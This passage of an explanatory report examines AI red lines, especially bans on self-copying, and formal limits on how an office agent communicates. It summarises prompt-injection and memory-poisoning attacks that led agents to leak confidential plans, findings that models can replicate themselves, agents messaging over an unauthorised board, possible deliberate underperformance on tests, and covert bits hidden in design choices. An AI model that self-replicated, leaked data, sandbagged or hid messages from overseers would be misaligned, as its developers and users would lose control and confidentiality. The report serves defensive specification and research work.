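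This is probably the main reason Russell distrusts safety measures that developers add to a finished system. In his talk *AI: What If We Succeed?* he calls the phrase "making AI safe" a conceptual trap and argues for systems with formal guarantees. The Senate testimony gives the example of training a language model on people's ratings of its answers, which makes dangerous answers rarer but does not eliminate them.

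### Bans on uses and bans on behaviours

The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines*, a March 2025 article to which Russell contributed, distinguishes unacceptable uses of AI from unacceptable behaviours by AI systems. The EU's limits on AI-based video surveillance concern use, because they restrict what people may do with the technology. A rule that an AI agent must not spy through webcams concerns behaviour, and it applies even when spying would help the agent fulfil a legitimate request.

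Suppose an employee who is about to resign tells the research agent to email the customer list to her private address. A ban on that use makes her liable, usually after the list has been sent, whereas a ban on the behaviour requires developers to build the agent beforehand so that it won't send the list, whoever asks.

That makes a behavioural ban much harder to test. Let $q(x)$ be the probability that the agent breaks the rule when it receives input $x$. Ordinary testing estimates the average of $q(x)$ over typical inputs, but the ban requires

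$$\max_x\, q(x) \leq \varepsilon.$$

If one input in ten million always makes the agent send the list and no other input does, the average probability of sending it is one in ten million, but the maximum is 1. A person who finds that input can use it repeatedly, and people do search for such inputs, known as jailbreaks. This is why *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a 2025 article on the OECD's AI policy site, OECD.AI, describes statistical error bounds as insufficient and calls for robust behaviour on essentially all human inputs.

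### Four versions of the ban on self-copying

The best-known text is the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Participants in the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, issued it after meeting in Beijing. Its five red lines are autonomous replication or improvement, power seeking, help with weapons of mass destruction, serious cyberattacks, and deceiving designers or regulators about any of these. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, a campaign launched in September 2025, urges governments to reach a political agreement by the end of 2026. It offers examples but endorses no particular red line, and it leaves the definitions to scientists and diplomats.

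| Text | What it rules out | Exception |
|---|---|---|
| IDAIS | A system being *able* to copy or improve itself, including by creating new systems of similar or greater abilities | Explicit human approval and assistance |
| World Economic Forum | A system autonomously creating copies of itself | None stated |
| OECD.AI article | A system copying or improving itself | Human approval |
| Global Call for AI Red Lines | Developing or deploying a system *capable* of replicating or significantly improving itself | Explicit human authorisation |

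The versions in the table differ on what counts as a violation. Suppose the research agent's model is skilled enough to install itself on a rented computer, but the company's software blocks every attempt. No copy appears, so the agent complies with the World Economic Forum's version. Whether it complies with the Beijing version depends on whether "able" refers to the model on its own, which could copy itself, or to the model inside the company's software, which can't. Under the Global Call's version, the developer may have broken the rule just by training the model.

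A ban on the capability to self-copy would also affect systems that already exist. In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) reported that 11 of the 32 systems they tested could create a separate, working copy of themselves. One of the models was small enough to run on a personal computer. A ban on the behaviour would leave such models legal but require their users to contain them. That requirement is easier to enforce inside a company than on the open internet.

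### Which restrictions make good red lines

Under the World Economic Forum article's three criteria, a forbidden behaviour should be well defined and measurable, obviously unacceptable, and banned in the same way across contexts, countries and times. The article also calls for compliance to require real engineering, beyond a simple filter on outputs. Several of its own examples fall short of the criteria, since whether advice helps someone build a weapon depends on what that person already knows, and defamation law differs between countries.

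The company's ban on self-copying meets these criteria well. Its ban on self-modification meets them less clearly, because useful agents routinely update their notes. The communication rule is useful to the company but would make a poor red line, because sending mail outside is normal for most agents and each company has its own list of approved recipients. The nearest public equivalents are narrower, such as the World Economic Forum's rule against passing private information to third parties without authorisation.

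The OECD.AI article suggests clarifying a vague ban by marking one boundary around behaviour that is definitely acceptable and another around behaviour that definitely isn't, then using case studies to shrink the grey area between them. Policymakers, regulators and experts do this work before the burden of proof passes to developers. The article tries the method on "power seeking" and suggests banning actions that give the system a substantially greater capability to achieve goals in future. That ban still seems too broad, because it could cover renting a second cloud computer for a long analysis or writing down which databases are reliable.

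### What laws and developers' rules require

A rule can forbid a behaviour, require a test for it, or require evidence that it won't occur. The legal bans in the OECD.AI overview mostly concern how AI is used. The EU AI Act, for example, prohibits subliminal manipulation, public social scoring and certain kinds of real-time biometric identification. The overview also lists state legislation in Texas, New York and California on matters such as manipulating children and unlawful deepfakes. None of the prohibitions it describes specifically covers an AI system copying itself, changing itself or communicating outside set channels, although general duties to manage risk may cover such behaviour. China has a rule requiring evidence, under which providers of generative AI must demonstrate that their models will not produce prohibited content.

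Developers' own rules tend to begin with a test of what a model can do. Pan and colleagues reported in early 2025 that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework listed self-replication with minimal human instruction among its critical risks. Anthropic and Google DeepMind had similar categories. OpenAI and Google DeepMind tested their models on parts of the task and concluded that the models could complete only a few of the key steps. The Global Call for AI Red Lines quotes another OpenAI provision, which requires development of models above a critical level of skill in cyberattacks to halt until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards and security controls.

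A dangerous capability therefore leads to a demand for safeguards, and a developer that has them may continue. The Beijing statement would rule out the capability itself unless people approve and assist. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, leading AI companies pledged to set thresholds beyond which severe risks would be intolerable "unless adequately mitigated", which also lets a developer with adequate safeguards continue. Such promises are also easy to publish. A post in *Charbel-Raphael's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, calls a published standard weak evidence that a laboratory will act when stopping would hurt it.

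*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) discusses what developers could report about models they use inside their own companies, including the risk that a model copies its weights outside the company. Proof that a model lacks the skills to do this would count in its favour. But the model might deliberately do badly on the test, and a failed attempt at self-copying is weak evidence of what the same model could do after more training or with better tools.

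The Beijing statement accepts a very wide range of evidence, including rigorous empirical evaluations, quantitative guarantees and mathematical proofs. A later IDAIS text, in Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, adds that developers must show their domestic authorities that they comply. The World Economic Forum article calls formal proof the gold standard and suggests that certification might include a *safety case*, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment.

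For many systems built on language models, current developers probably can't demonstrate compliance, according to the OECD.AI article, because people don't understand the models' internal workings well enough to make high-confidence claims about them. The article also suggests that anyone who could predict the outputs would find violations, because the models learn by imitating people, who do unsafe things. This is a plausible guess, and it concerns the model more than the complete system. A company that can't prove anything about how the model tends to behave may still be able to prove that the surrounding software never carries out an unapproved start command, as Moon and Varshney did for comparable rules.

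Critics could object that a burden nobody can meet amounts to a ban on language models. The article replies that the required level of safety depends on what people need protection from, not on what developers can currently do. Nuclear regulators can demand a failure rate before anyone knows how to build a plant that achieves it. This argument is persuasive for catastrophic outcomes, but it would be a strange way to set the standard for an office agent that might start an extra copy of itself on the company's own server.

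### Testing one sentence

A shortened form of the Beijing red line reads, "No AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval." An engineer checking the research agent against this rule would have trouble applying almost every word.

The effect of a ban on the agent copying or modifying itself depends on what "itself" means. The agent consists of a language model, the program that runs it, its instructions and its notes. If "itself" means only the model, the agent may still rewrite the program. If it means one particular agent, two agents can evade the ban by copying each other. The Beijing text mostly prevents this, because it also covers creating new systems of similar or greater abilities.

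A backup of the model's files on a second disk is a copy in the everyday sense, but it does nothing until someone starts it. Pan and colleagues count only a running replica with the same functionality. Their definition would therefore exclude both the backup and a smaller version that can do most of the agent's work, though the Beijing wording might cover the smaller version.

The log can show that the agent changed a file, but not that the change improved the agent. That requires comparing its performance before and after, and the result may vary by task. A note about a faster database probably improves the agent. Deleting the instruction to ask for approval might not, in which case a rule against self-improvement would permit it. "Change" is therefore the better word for safety, and the company's draft already uses it. The Global Call's "significantly" reduces the number of trivial violations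 but requires someone to choose a threshold.

The sentence requiring approval for copying doesn't specify who may approve, what they approve or for how long. A manager might tick a box during installation that covers every future copy, or approve two hundred requests a day without reading them. The agent might also describe a request misleadingly. The Beijing statement helps a little. It requires human assistance as well as approval, so a person has to take part in the copying. Its red line on deception also covers systems that consistently mislead their designers about the other red lines.

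### What a list of bans leaves out

*PRISM Risk Signal Framework* (2026) argues that bans on particular cases can never be complete. A rule against instructions for making a drug, for example, has to cover every formulation and every context. Developers discover new dangerous outputs after they occur and then add bans. The paper proposes red lines for the patterns of reasoning that lead to dangerous outputs.

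The criticism is strongest for rules about content, since people can phrase a harmful request in endless ways. It is weaker for self-copying by an agent with a fixed set of tools, because the company can list the permitted ways to start a program and treat everything else as a violation. A log of start commands is also much easier to check than a model's reasoning. But a public red line has to cover systems whose tools nobody has listed yet, so it can't rely on such a list.

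A more worrying objection is that a system far more capable than people might gain control without copying itself, hacking or doing anything else on the list. Critics of the red-line proposals have therefore argued that the most important ban would be on building superintelligence at all.

Supporters reply that a ban on self-improvement applies to the precursors of such a system, while people can still stop them. The reply has some force, but it depends on a definition of self-improvement that doesn't exist yet. Developers already use AI to write code and evaluate models, and a definition that covered every use of AI in AI research would forbid this ordinary work. If the definition covered only fully autonomous research, a project would stay legal as long as a person approved each step, even without understanding it. Russell concedes in his testimony that nobody can say exactly which precursors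 are dangerous. He defends specific bans on the more modest ground that they would push developers to learn how to make AI systems predictable and controllable, which would be useful for stronger guarantees later.

The testimony also proposes a fallback, which it calls a termination obligation. Providers would have to be able to shut down a system, its copies and anything active that it created, and to do so when they detect certain events, such as self-replication. This fallback doesn't require a complete list of forbidden behaviours, but somebody must notice the problem and the shutdown must still work.

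### Changes to the research agent's specification

Before it defines its terms any further, the company can apply the two-boundary method to its three restrictions:

| Restriction | Clearly allowed | Clearly forbidden | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication | Mailing a report to a listed client | Mailing the customer list to a stranger | A web search whose wording reveals a client's plans |
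| Self-copying | Running a spreadsheet script on a rented computer | Starting the same model, with the same instructions and notes, on an outside computer without approval | A cloud job that calls the same model with different instructions |
| Self-modification | Noting that a statistics site has moved | Rewriting its own program | A note that small jobs don't need approval |

As the OECD.AI article recommends for behavioural red lines, the company applies its rules to every input, including instructions from senior staff. The public texts don't fully specify what counts as approval, so the company accepts the event $\textit{approve}$ only if a named employee issues it for one specific instance, through a system that the agent can't write to.

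Russell's fallback becomes a sixth rule. Let $\textit{breach}$ be the moment when the monitoring software detects an unapproved instance, and let $\Diamond_{\leq 60}$ mean "within 60 seconds":

$$\Box\,(\textit{breach} \rightarrow \Diamond_{\leq 60}\, \textit{all stopped})$$

Here "all" includes the agent, every instance it started and every instance those started in turn. If the agent obeys rule 2 and the monitor raises no false alarms, $\textit{breach}$ never happens and rule 6 is true automatically. A proof of rule 6 is therefore useful only if it doesn't assume rule 2. The company has to show that the shutdown works when an unapproved copy is already running.

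## Writing a limit on communication

Rule 1 in the research agent's draft specification is about the simplest limit on communication that a program can check:

$$\Box\,\big(\textit{send}(c, r) \rightarrow \textit{channel}(c) \land \textit{approved}(r)\big)$$

The checking program needs a list of approved channels $c$ and a list of approved recipients $r$, and it can ignore the message itself. This also makes the rule weak, because the agent can email the customer list or the company's takeover plans to any approved client without breaking the rule.

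### What a list of destinations lets through

It is often unclear what counts as a destination. Suppose the company approves a website where staff and clients edit shared pages. An outsider can create a page there and invite the agent to it, so the recipients that matter are the people who can open that page. Fetching a web page can also send information out, just as a web search can. The agent transmits the page's address to a server, and it can put the contents of a file into that address. The rule therefore has to cover every request that leaves the company, including requests meant to retrieve information.

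This is harder for an agent that operates a browser with clicks and keystrokes, because a log entry such as "click at this position" doesn't show whether the click sent anything. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called ceLLMate that instead applies its rules to the messages between the browser and the website. Any effect the agent has on the website shows up in those messages.

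A list of known channels can also be incomplete. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on a board that nobody had authorised.

### Labels on data

To restrict content as well, the company can give every file a label: 0 for public, 1 for internal, 2 for confidential. Every recipient gets a clearance on the same scale. With $x$ for the message, the rule becomes

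$$\Box\,\big(\textit{send}(c, r, x) \rightarrow \textit{channel}(c) \land \textit{approved}(r) \land \textit{label}(x) \leq \textit{clearance}(r)\big).$$

The added condition is known as "no write down" and comes from Bell–LaPadula, a classic model of multi-level security. It needs labels for text that the agent writes itself. The usual method is to give new text the highest label among its sources:

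$$\textit{label}(x) = \max\{\textit{label}(y) : x \text{ depends on } y\}$$

A report that draws on a public statistics page and a confidential price list is then confidential.

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) presents FORGE, a monitor that enforces rules of this kind. FORGE keeps a graph of every event in a run, with an arrow from each event to any later event that may depend on it. Before the agent sends an email, FORGE follows the arrows backwards from the email to check what could have influenced it. The rules are written in Datalog, a database query language that can follow chains of arrows of any length.

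They tested it on an agent running GPT-4.1-mini, a small and by now old model, with access to a file system whose files ranged from unclassified to top secret. In the attack scenario, somebody asked the agent to summarise an outside document and email the summary. The document contained hidden instructions to send top-secret merger plans to an outside address. In the harmless scenario, the agent had to summarise an internal quarterly report for a colleague. There were five trials of each configuration:

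| Configuration | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Clearance rules, agent cleared for top secret | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Clearance rules, agent cleared for secret only | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| "Toxic flow" rule | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| No enforcement, prompt forbidding leaks | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

With only the prompt, the model treated the document's story about a mandatory compliance audit as true and sent the plans every time. Five trials without a successful attack are too few to rule out a true success rate as high as 45%. But FORGE's decision doesn't depend on what the model treats as true, so the trials mainly confirm that the labels and rules worked as intended in this scenario. The better evidence for the guarantee is the argument behind it, which requires that FORGE intercept every relevant action and that its graph include every relevant dependency. Palumbo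 and colleagues don't extend the guarantee to channels they haven't connected to FORGE, such as raw network connections that the agent's code opens by itself.

The toxic-flow rule is more permissive than clearances. It blocks a mail only if the recipient is external and the mail depends on both sensitive data and untrusted input:

$$\Box\,\big(\textit{send}(c, r, x) \land \textit{external}(r) \rightarrow \neg(\textit{secret}(x) \land \textit{untrusted}(x))\big)$$

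This stops a malicious web page from stealing a file. It would not stop an employee who is about to resign from having the agent send the customer list to her private address, because no untrusted input is involved. The clearance rule would stop her if that address has no clearance for confidential files.

### Limits on what the agent may learn

A limit on communication can also apply to what comes in. The counterpart of "no write down" is "no read up":

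$$\Box\,\big(\textit{read}(x) \rightarrow \textit{label}(x) \leq \textit{clearance}(\textit{agent})\big)$$

In the table, an agent cleared for top secret may open the merger plans, but it can then mail only people with the same clearance. An agent cleared for secret can't open them at all. Limiting what an agent can read is more robust than limiting whom it can mail, because an agent that never read the plans can't leak them, even through a channel that nobody thought of.

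A fixed clearance is too coarse because what an agent needs to know depends on its task. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of an agent told to comment on one issue in a software project. It needs access to that issue and its comment box, but to nothing else in the user's account. Similarly, an agent answering a question about cold storage in Poland doesn't need the customer list. A person or a system has to derive these permissions from each new request, and Christodorescu and colleagues consider doing this securely an open research problem.

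Palumbo and colleagues also tested a limit on what agents could learn without approval. Their system used several GPT-4.1 agents to investigate the side effects of drugs. An agent could query the US database of drug labels only if a supervisor had approved access for that session and the query was on behalf of a user with the right role. Without enforcement, the agents made 40 unauthorised queries across 15 trials. With FORGE, they made none. The answers were correct in all 15 trials both with and without FORGE. The average run time increased from 59 to 67 seconds with FORGE, because blocked agents had to ask for approval and try again.

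Rules about which files an agent may read don't stop it from learning confidential information in other ways. If a client's deliveries, job advertisements and new warehouse lease are public, the agent may infer the client's expansion plans from them. A colleague can also paste a confidential paragraph into a question, and the language model may have learned a confidential fact during training, before these rules applied.

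### Noninterference

Labels on text can miss information that the agent reveals without writing anything. Suppose an outsider shares a page with twenty company names, ten real customers and ten invented, and asks the agent to delete any that aren't customers. The agent checks the customer list and deletes the ten invented names. The outsider can now identify the ten real customers from the names that remain, even though the agent wrote no text.

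Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026), in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, tested this attack and two others. In one, the outsider asks the agent to fill in its part of a shared document. In the other, the outsider asks for a reply containing only the word "completed", while a separate page contains an instruction to write down the details. The agent had been instructed to get the data owner's consent before answering any request for information. Earlier attacks on this defence had extracted at most 3% of the protected items. The new ones extracted 44% to 76%, mostly because the model didn't recognise the task as a request for information.

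Noninterference forbids the effect without having to list the ways of achieving it. Let $\textit{out}(p, s, \rho)$ be everything that outsiders can observe when the public inputs are $p$, the secret files are $s$ and the model's random draws are $\rho$. The requirement is

$$\text{for all } p, \rho, s, s': \quad \textit{out}(p, s, \rho) = \textit{out}(p, s', \rho).$$

A different customer list would leave different names on the shared page, so the clean-up breaks the rule. Developers can look for violations by swapping the secret files between runs, but they can't prove there are none this way because there are too many possible files and inputs to test.

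One way to prove noninterference is to apply labels very strictly. Once the agent has read anything secret, everything it does counts as secret, including deletions, and it can't act on the outside world. *Trojan Hippo Bench* (Das, Beurer-Kellner et al., 2026) proves such a result for an email assistant with long-term memory. In the attack it aims to stop, an outsider sends an email with hidden instructions, which the assistant stores in its memory. Many sessions later, the user mentions their taxes, and the assistant retrieves the instructions and forwards the user's message to the outsider. With 100 harmless sessions in between, the attack still succeeded in 80% to 100% of tests on Gemini 3.1 Pro, depending on the type of memory.

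Their policy works like this:

- A session becomes tainted when the assistant reads the inbox or retrieves a tainted memory, and it stays tainted until it ends.
- Any memory that the assistant writes during a tainted session is tainted.
- The assistant can't send anything during a tainted session.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the stored instructions cause the assistant to send an email. The session must then be untainted, since otherwise the policy would have blocked the email. But the assistant stored the instructions after reading the inbox, so that memory is tainted, and retrieving it taints the session. In the experiments, the policy reduced the attack's success rate to zero for both models tested and all types of memory.

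Das and colleagues call this a non-interference result, but it is narrower than the definition above because it establishes that a tainted session sends nothing and doesn't compare two runs. An outsider can still influence what leaves the mailbox by writing an email that the memory system retrieves whenever the user mentions taxes. Each of those sessions would then be unable to send, so the user's accountant would not get mail that he would otherwise have received. This interference is much less harmful than theft, but the result doesn't rule it out. The guarantee also assumes that the taint always follows the data. Das and colleagues list two open problems with this assumption. An agent may turn tainted content into an unlabeled memory, and the arguments of tool calls may carry hidden signals.

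Full noninterference is too strict for most of the research agent's work. For example, a useful quote for a client must depend on the confidential price list. The definition also covers only what $\textit{out}$ includes. If $\textit{out}$ omits arrival times, the agent can signal by sending mail early or late.

### A budget in bits

Between no dependence on secrets and unlimited dependence, the company can allow a fixed amount. Suppose outsiders can see one of $n_i$ possibilities at step $i$, such as two for a yes-or-no reply. A budget of $B$ bits is the condition

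$$\sum_i \log_2 n_i \leq B.$$

Noninterference corresponds to a budget of zero. If the agent's software fixes the number of possibilities at each step, a monitor can keep a running total, which is much easier than comparing runs.

An agent that can only answer yes or no, and does so 1,000 times a day, reveals at most 1,000 bits a day, or 125 bytes. A single free-text message of 2,000 one-byte characters can carry up to 16,000 bits. Ordinary English carries far less, but the limit has to hold even if the agent uses the characters as a code. A customer list with 5,000 entries of 50 bytes each comes to 2 million bits, which the agent could leak in about five and a half years of yes-or-no answers or in 125 free-text messages.

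These figures assume that every reply arrives and that its timing carries no information. If the agent can also stay silent, each reply has three possible outcomes and carries up to 1.58 bits, so the daily total rises to about 1,585. If it can choose the second within a given minute when it says yes or no, each reply has 120 possible outcomes, and the total is about 6,900 bits a day. The company can prevent the agent from using timing to send information by releasing the replies at fixed times.

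A budget of $B$ bits limits how much easier the agent's output can make a secret to guess. Someone who hasn't seen the output could guess it at random, with at least a $1/2^B$ chance of being right, and then guess the secret as if they had seen it. Seeing the output can therefore multiply the chance of guessing the secret by at most $2^B$. For a random four-digit code, three bits raise that chance from 1 in 10,000 to at most 8 in 10,000, but 14 bits are enough to reveal the whole code. Bit budgets therefore suit large secrets, such as a model's weights, and do little to protect short ones, since an agent allowed 1,000 bits a day can send out a 128-bit encryption key well within a day.

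The number of bits in a message also doesn't measure the harm it can do, because one bit is enough to tell a competitor whether the company will bid for a contract.

### Why labels spread

The rules so far never lower a label, which causes trouble for an agent that rereads its own notes. Suppose 5% of the research agent's tasks involve a confidential file, and each of these adds a line to the notes. The chance that the notes are confidential is over 50% after 14 tasks and about 95% after 60. Once the notes are confidential, everything the agent writes is too, including a summary of a public web page, and the agent can no longer mail most of its clients. Staff would probably respond by raising everyone's clearance, which would defeat the purpose of the labels.

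In an ordinary program, analysts can limit this spread by reading the code. If a function adds two public numbers, the result is public, whatever else is in the computer's memory. A language model computes each word from everything in its context, using billions of numerical weights, and nobody can reliably tell from these which documents affected the output. Searching the output for secret phrases isn't enough, because the model can paraphrase. The safe assumption is that every output depends on everything the model has read, and FORGE applies this assumption to each message a model produces. A less cautious approach, which Shim and colleagues attribute to Siddiqui and colleagues, estimates which sources influenced the output and gives it only those sources' labels. This keeps more text usable, but a wrong estimate can remove a label the output needs.

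Another approach is to keep labelled data out of the main model's context. In *SPA* (2026), Girrens and Wang have a model write a complete plan before it sees any data. A program then traces how labels would flow through the plan and rejects the plan if confidential data could reach the wrong destination or untrusted data could steer a sensitive action. When a later task needs an earlier result, the planning model sees only a description of that result.

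*Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) lets the agent look at data as it works, but the agent can act only by writing Haskell programs. Haskell's type checker can reject a program before it runs if the program attempts a kind of action that its declared type doesn't allow. The paper's system, Elba, handles labels with an existing Haskell library that tracks what each computation has read. The main agent can ask a helper to read an untrusted message and draft a reply. The main agent gets the draft back in a sealed container and can pass it to the mail tool unopened, so the agent's own label stays low. The mail tool checks the container's label.

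Zhou and colleagues tested Elba on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office tasks in which some of the data contains planted instructions. They paired each of 21 tasks in the workplace chat program Slack with each of 5 attacks, for 105 pairs, and tested four recent models: Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8, GPT 5.4 and Sonnet 5. All four models resisted the attack in every pair even with the policies switched off, both in Elba and in CaMeL, an earlier system used for comparison. These attacks can therefore no longer show whether one defence is better than another.

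Zhou and colleagues therefore forced the models to fail by modifying the system. Whenever a helper received data with a planted instruction, the system deleted the helper's real task and left only the attacker's text. Over seven repetitions, or 735 runs per model, the models without policies resisted between 425 and 621 attacks. With policies, the system resisted all 735 for every model. The benchmark had scored 29 of the 2,940 runs with policies as successful attacks because the agent opened a particular web address, but Zhou and colleagues checked each one and found no violation. This is a good test of what the policies prevent after an attack has fooled a model, but it doesn't measure how often attacks fool models.

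The policies are expensive in all of these experiments:

| System and test | Successful attacks, without and with label policy | Tasks completed, without and with label policy |
|---|---|---|
| FORGE, GPT-4o on AgentDojo | 14.1% → 0.6% | 83.7% → 33.2% |
| Elba, forced failures, range over four models | 15.5–42.2% → 0% | 67.2–75.9% → 40.0–47.8% |
| Email assistant, Gemini 3.1 Pro with searchable memory | 85% → 0% | 99% → 71% |

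The rows aren't comparable because the tasks differ and Elba's agents were under attack while they worked. SPA's label checks similarly reduced the share of completed AgentDojo tasks, from 53% to 29%. Girrens and Wang say this is mainly because many legitimate tasks require the agent to act on information from outside, which the checks forbid. The 71% for the email assistant makes the policy look less restrictive than it is, because it averages seven kinds of task. The policy makes it impossible to read the inbox and then reply in the same session, which is most of what people want from an email assistant.

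More precise rules recover some of the loss. Palumbo and colleagues also wrote a policy that checks for each action whether the user asked for it and whether the recipient came from an acceptable source. The agent could then act even after reading something untrusted. It completed 62.5% of the tasks, and 0.9% of the attacks succeeded.

### Declassification

*Declassification* is a controlled exception that lets labelled information out. In the formula, the company replaces $\textit{label}(x) \leq \textit{clearance}(r)$ with

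$$\textit{label}(x) \leq \textit{clearance}(r) \;\lor\; \textit{released}(x, r),$$

where $\textit{released}(x, r)$ is true if an authorised step has cleared this particular text for this recipient. The step might be an employee's approval, which works until there are so many requests that nobody reads them. It might also be a fixed calculation. The company may be happy to publish its number of customers, rounded to the nearest thousand, even though the list itself is confidential. A simple program can do the rounding, and the company knows in advance how much each answer reveals.

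Neither method suits free text, so Shim and colleagues use a second language model. In their system, FlowSeal, a program intercepts every attempt to write or share something. It allows messages to approved recipients and blocks messages to known bad ones. For everyone else, it passes the protected records and the proposed message to the second model, which returns only "safe" or "blocked", because giving reasons might reveal something about the records. The second model is not given the conversation in which the outsider talked the agent into sending the message. In tests with eight attacks, at most 3.3% of the protected items leaked, and the agent completed 72.4% of its harmless tasks, compared with 75.9% under the best prompt-based defence.

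This is a much smaller sacrifice than strict labels seem to require, although the benchmarks differ. Shim and colleagues prove that no protected information reaches an unauthorised recipient unless the second model wrongly answers "safe", so the guarantee is only as reliable as that model. Christodorescu and colleagues doubt that a language model can do this reliably. An attacker can search for the 1% of cases in which a 99% accurate enforcement mechanism fails. With 100 independent attempts, the chance that at least one gets through is 63%. The proposed message may also contain text that the attacker dictated, perhaps with instructions for the second model, and Shim and colleagues did not study attacks by hidden instruction. FlowSeal seems reliable enough to control messages about a colleague's calendar, but not messages about the takeover plans.

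### Influence through permitted output

Even perfectly enforced rules can't stop an attack that uses output they allow. Palumbo and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if its forbidden action had actually gone through, and between 0.2% and 0.3% of attacks still succeeded in the runs with label or source checks. All of these worked through the agent's final written answer to the user, which FORGE didn't check.

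A much more capable system could do greater harm in the same way, by persuading people. A commenter on Skalse's announcement of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* raised this as an objection to the whole approach. The commenter argued that formal boundaries around a system might be achievable but wouldn't be sufficient, because they can't separate desirable influences on people's minds from undesirable ones. A good book may radically change a reader's ideas, and nobody has a specification that would allow this but forbid driving the reader insane.

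David Dalrymple, who posts as davidad, largely accepted the point and proposed restricting the systems instead. He replied that until researchers know how to align AI with human values in general, highly capable systems should influence people's minds only by achieving goals that people agreed on beforehand. This restriction would rule out general-purpose chatbots of that capability, but it would allow robots that install solar panels without harming animals or existing buildings and talk to people only by following a highly structured script. He thought such narrow uses could still produce enormous economic growth.

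He also described a way around his own proposal. A malicious system that designs machines could hide messages in details that don't affect how the machines work. If 1,024 designs are equally good, the choice between them can carry 10 bits. He suggested training that penalises both needless complexity and strongly favouring some designs over equally simple ones. He wanted to fund an experiment on this.

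The commenter objected that a system can manipulate people by leaving things out, which adds no complexity, and that a penalty strong enough to exclude every harmful surprise would probably exclude the helpful ones too. The commenter granted that manipulating people indirectly without adding much complexity is probably very hard, but expected these systems to be able to do many very hard things.

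Dalrymple's restriction is convincing for the solar-panel robots, because a short script leaves little room for persuasion. It does not help with the research agent, whose job is to write free text that changes what the manager thinks. A report that contains only public facts and goes only to an approved reader could still lead the company into a bad contract. The limits in this section can protect the company's secrets, but protecting the manager from a misleading report requires another safeguard, such as a second source or a person who checks the claims.

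### The research agent's new communication rule

The company now counts every outgoing request as a send event, including searches and page fetches, and replaces rule 1 with a rule for sending and a rule for reading:

$$\Box\,\big(\textit{send}(c, r, x) \rightarrow \textit{channel}(c) \land \textit{approved}(r) \land (\textit{label}(x) \leq \textit{clearance}(r) \lor \textit{released}(x, r))\big)$$

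$$\Box\,\big(\textit{read}(x) \rightarrow \textit{label}(x) \leq \textit{ceiling}\big)$$

Staff set the ceiling for each task, and the agent can't change it. The company splits the notes into one file per level to stop labels from spreading through them. The agent loads only the files at or below the ceiling, and it writes new notes to the file that matches the highest label it has read so far. During a task with a public ceiling, the agent therefore never reads a confidential note, and the results stay public.

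The takeover plans are above every ceiling. Since the agent never reads them, changing them doesn't affect what it sends, as long as staff who know the plans don't let them influence the instructions they give the agent. This gives noninterference for the most sensitive files without any analysis of the language model.

Searches were an unsettled case, because their wording can reveal a client's plans. A search provider has only public clearance, so the agent has to finish its unrestricted searches before it opens an internal file. After that, it can choose only from 16 fixed queries that staff have released, in at most 50 fixed time slots a day. Counting the option of not searching, each slot has 17 possibilities, so the searches can carry about 204 bits a day. At that rate, the customer list would take about 27 years to leak. A password would take less than a day, so the company puts its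 passwords above every ceiling too.

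## Writing a limit on self-copying

Rule 2 of the research agent's draft requires a new approval before each new instance. The log can record that the agent started a program on a certain machine at 10:14, but not whether that program was another instance of the agent, because this depends on the predicate "is a copy of this system", which the draft uses without defining.

### What counts as a copy

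A program can recognise an exact copy by comparing the files bit by bit. A rule that covered only exact copies would be easy to evade, because changing one of a model's billions of weights makes the files differ but hardly affects what the model does. The published definitions therefore refer to what the copy can do.

Pan and colleagues require that the system create a running replica with the same functionality, without human help, on a device it has access to. The replica must also be separate, so that it would keep working if the original stopped. This is why they tested models that people can run on their own machines. If an agent calls OpenAI's o1 over the internet, a copy of the agent calls the same servers, and both stop when OpenAI shuts those servers down.

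Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) defines self-copying as an agent deploying a complete, functional replica of itself on other machines without human supervision. The replica includes the agent's model weights, application code and runtime environment (the supporting software that the code needs). An update with the same title by Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) keeps this definition. The Beijing statement is broader because it also covers new systems of similar or greater abilities, whatever their components.

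Suppose that in each of the following cases the agent acts by itself and nobody has approved it:

| Case | Pan and colleagues | Shanghai AI Lab | Beijing statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backup of the weights on a second disk | No, it isn't running | No, it isn't deployed | Unclear, it's a copy that does nothing |
| Automatic scaling: the agent sets the cloud platform to run more instances when demand rises | Yes, if each has its own model | Yes, if they run on other machines with their own weights | Yes |
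| Running copy with weights compressed to half the size | Only if it works as well as the original | Unclear, the weights are no longer the same | Yes, if its abilities are similar |
| Smaller model trained on the agent's outputs | Only if it works as well, which is unlikely | No, the weights are new | Yes, if its abilities are similar |
| Sub-agent that calls the same model server | No, it depends on that server | No, the weights stay where they are | Unclear, it may be a new system |
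| Fresh instance on another computer, with its own weights and the old one's notes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The definitions agree fully only on the last case, and even there the answer depends on who acts. If staff move the agent to a new computer and load its old notes, the same files end up running on the same machine as if the agent had done it, but none of the definitions counts this as self-replication. The notes don't affect the answer under the narrower two definitions, but they matter to the company because an instance that has them can continue the old one's unfinished work.

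The company could try to define "similar abilities" with a test. A program might count as a copy if it scores at least 90% of what the agent scores on a set of typical tasks. A compressed version that scores 89% would then not count as a copy, although it may be just as troublesome. Small losses also add up. If each generation keeps 95% of its parent's score, every instance counts as a copy of its parent, but the fourteenth generation has less than half the score of the original. Worse, the company would have to run the suspicious program to test it, which is what the rule is supposed to prevent.

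### A rule about starting instances

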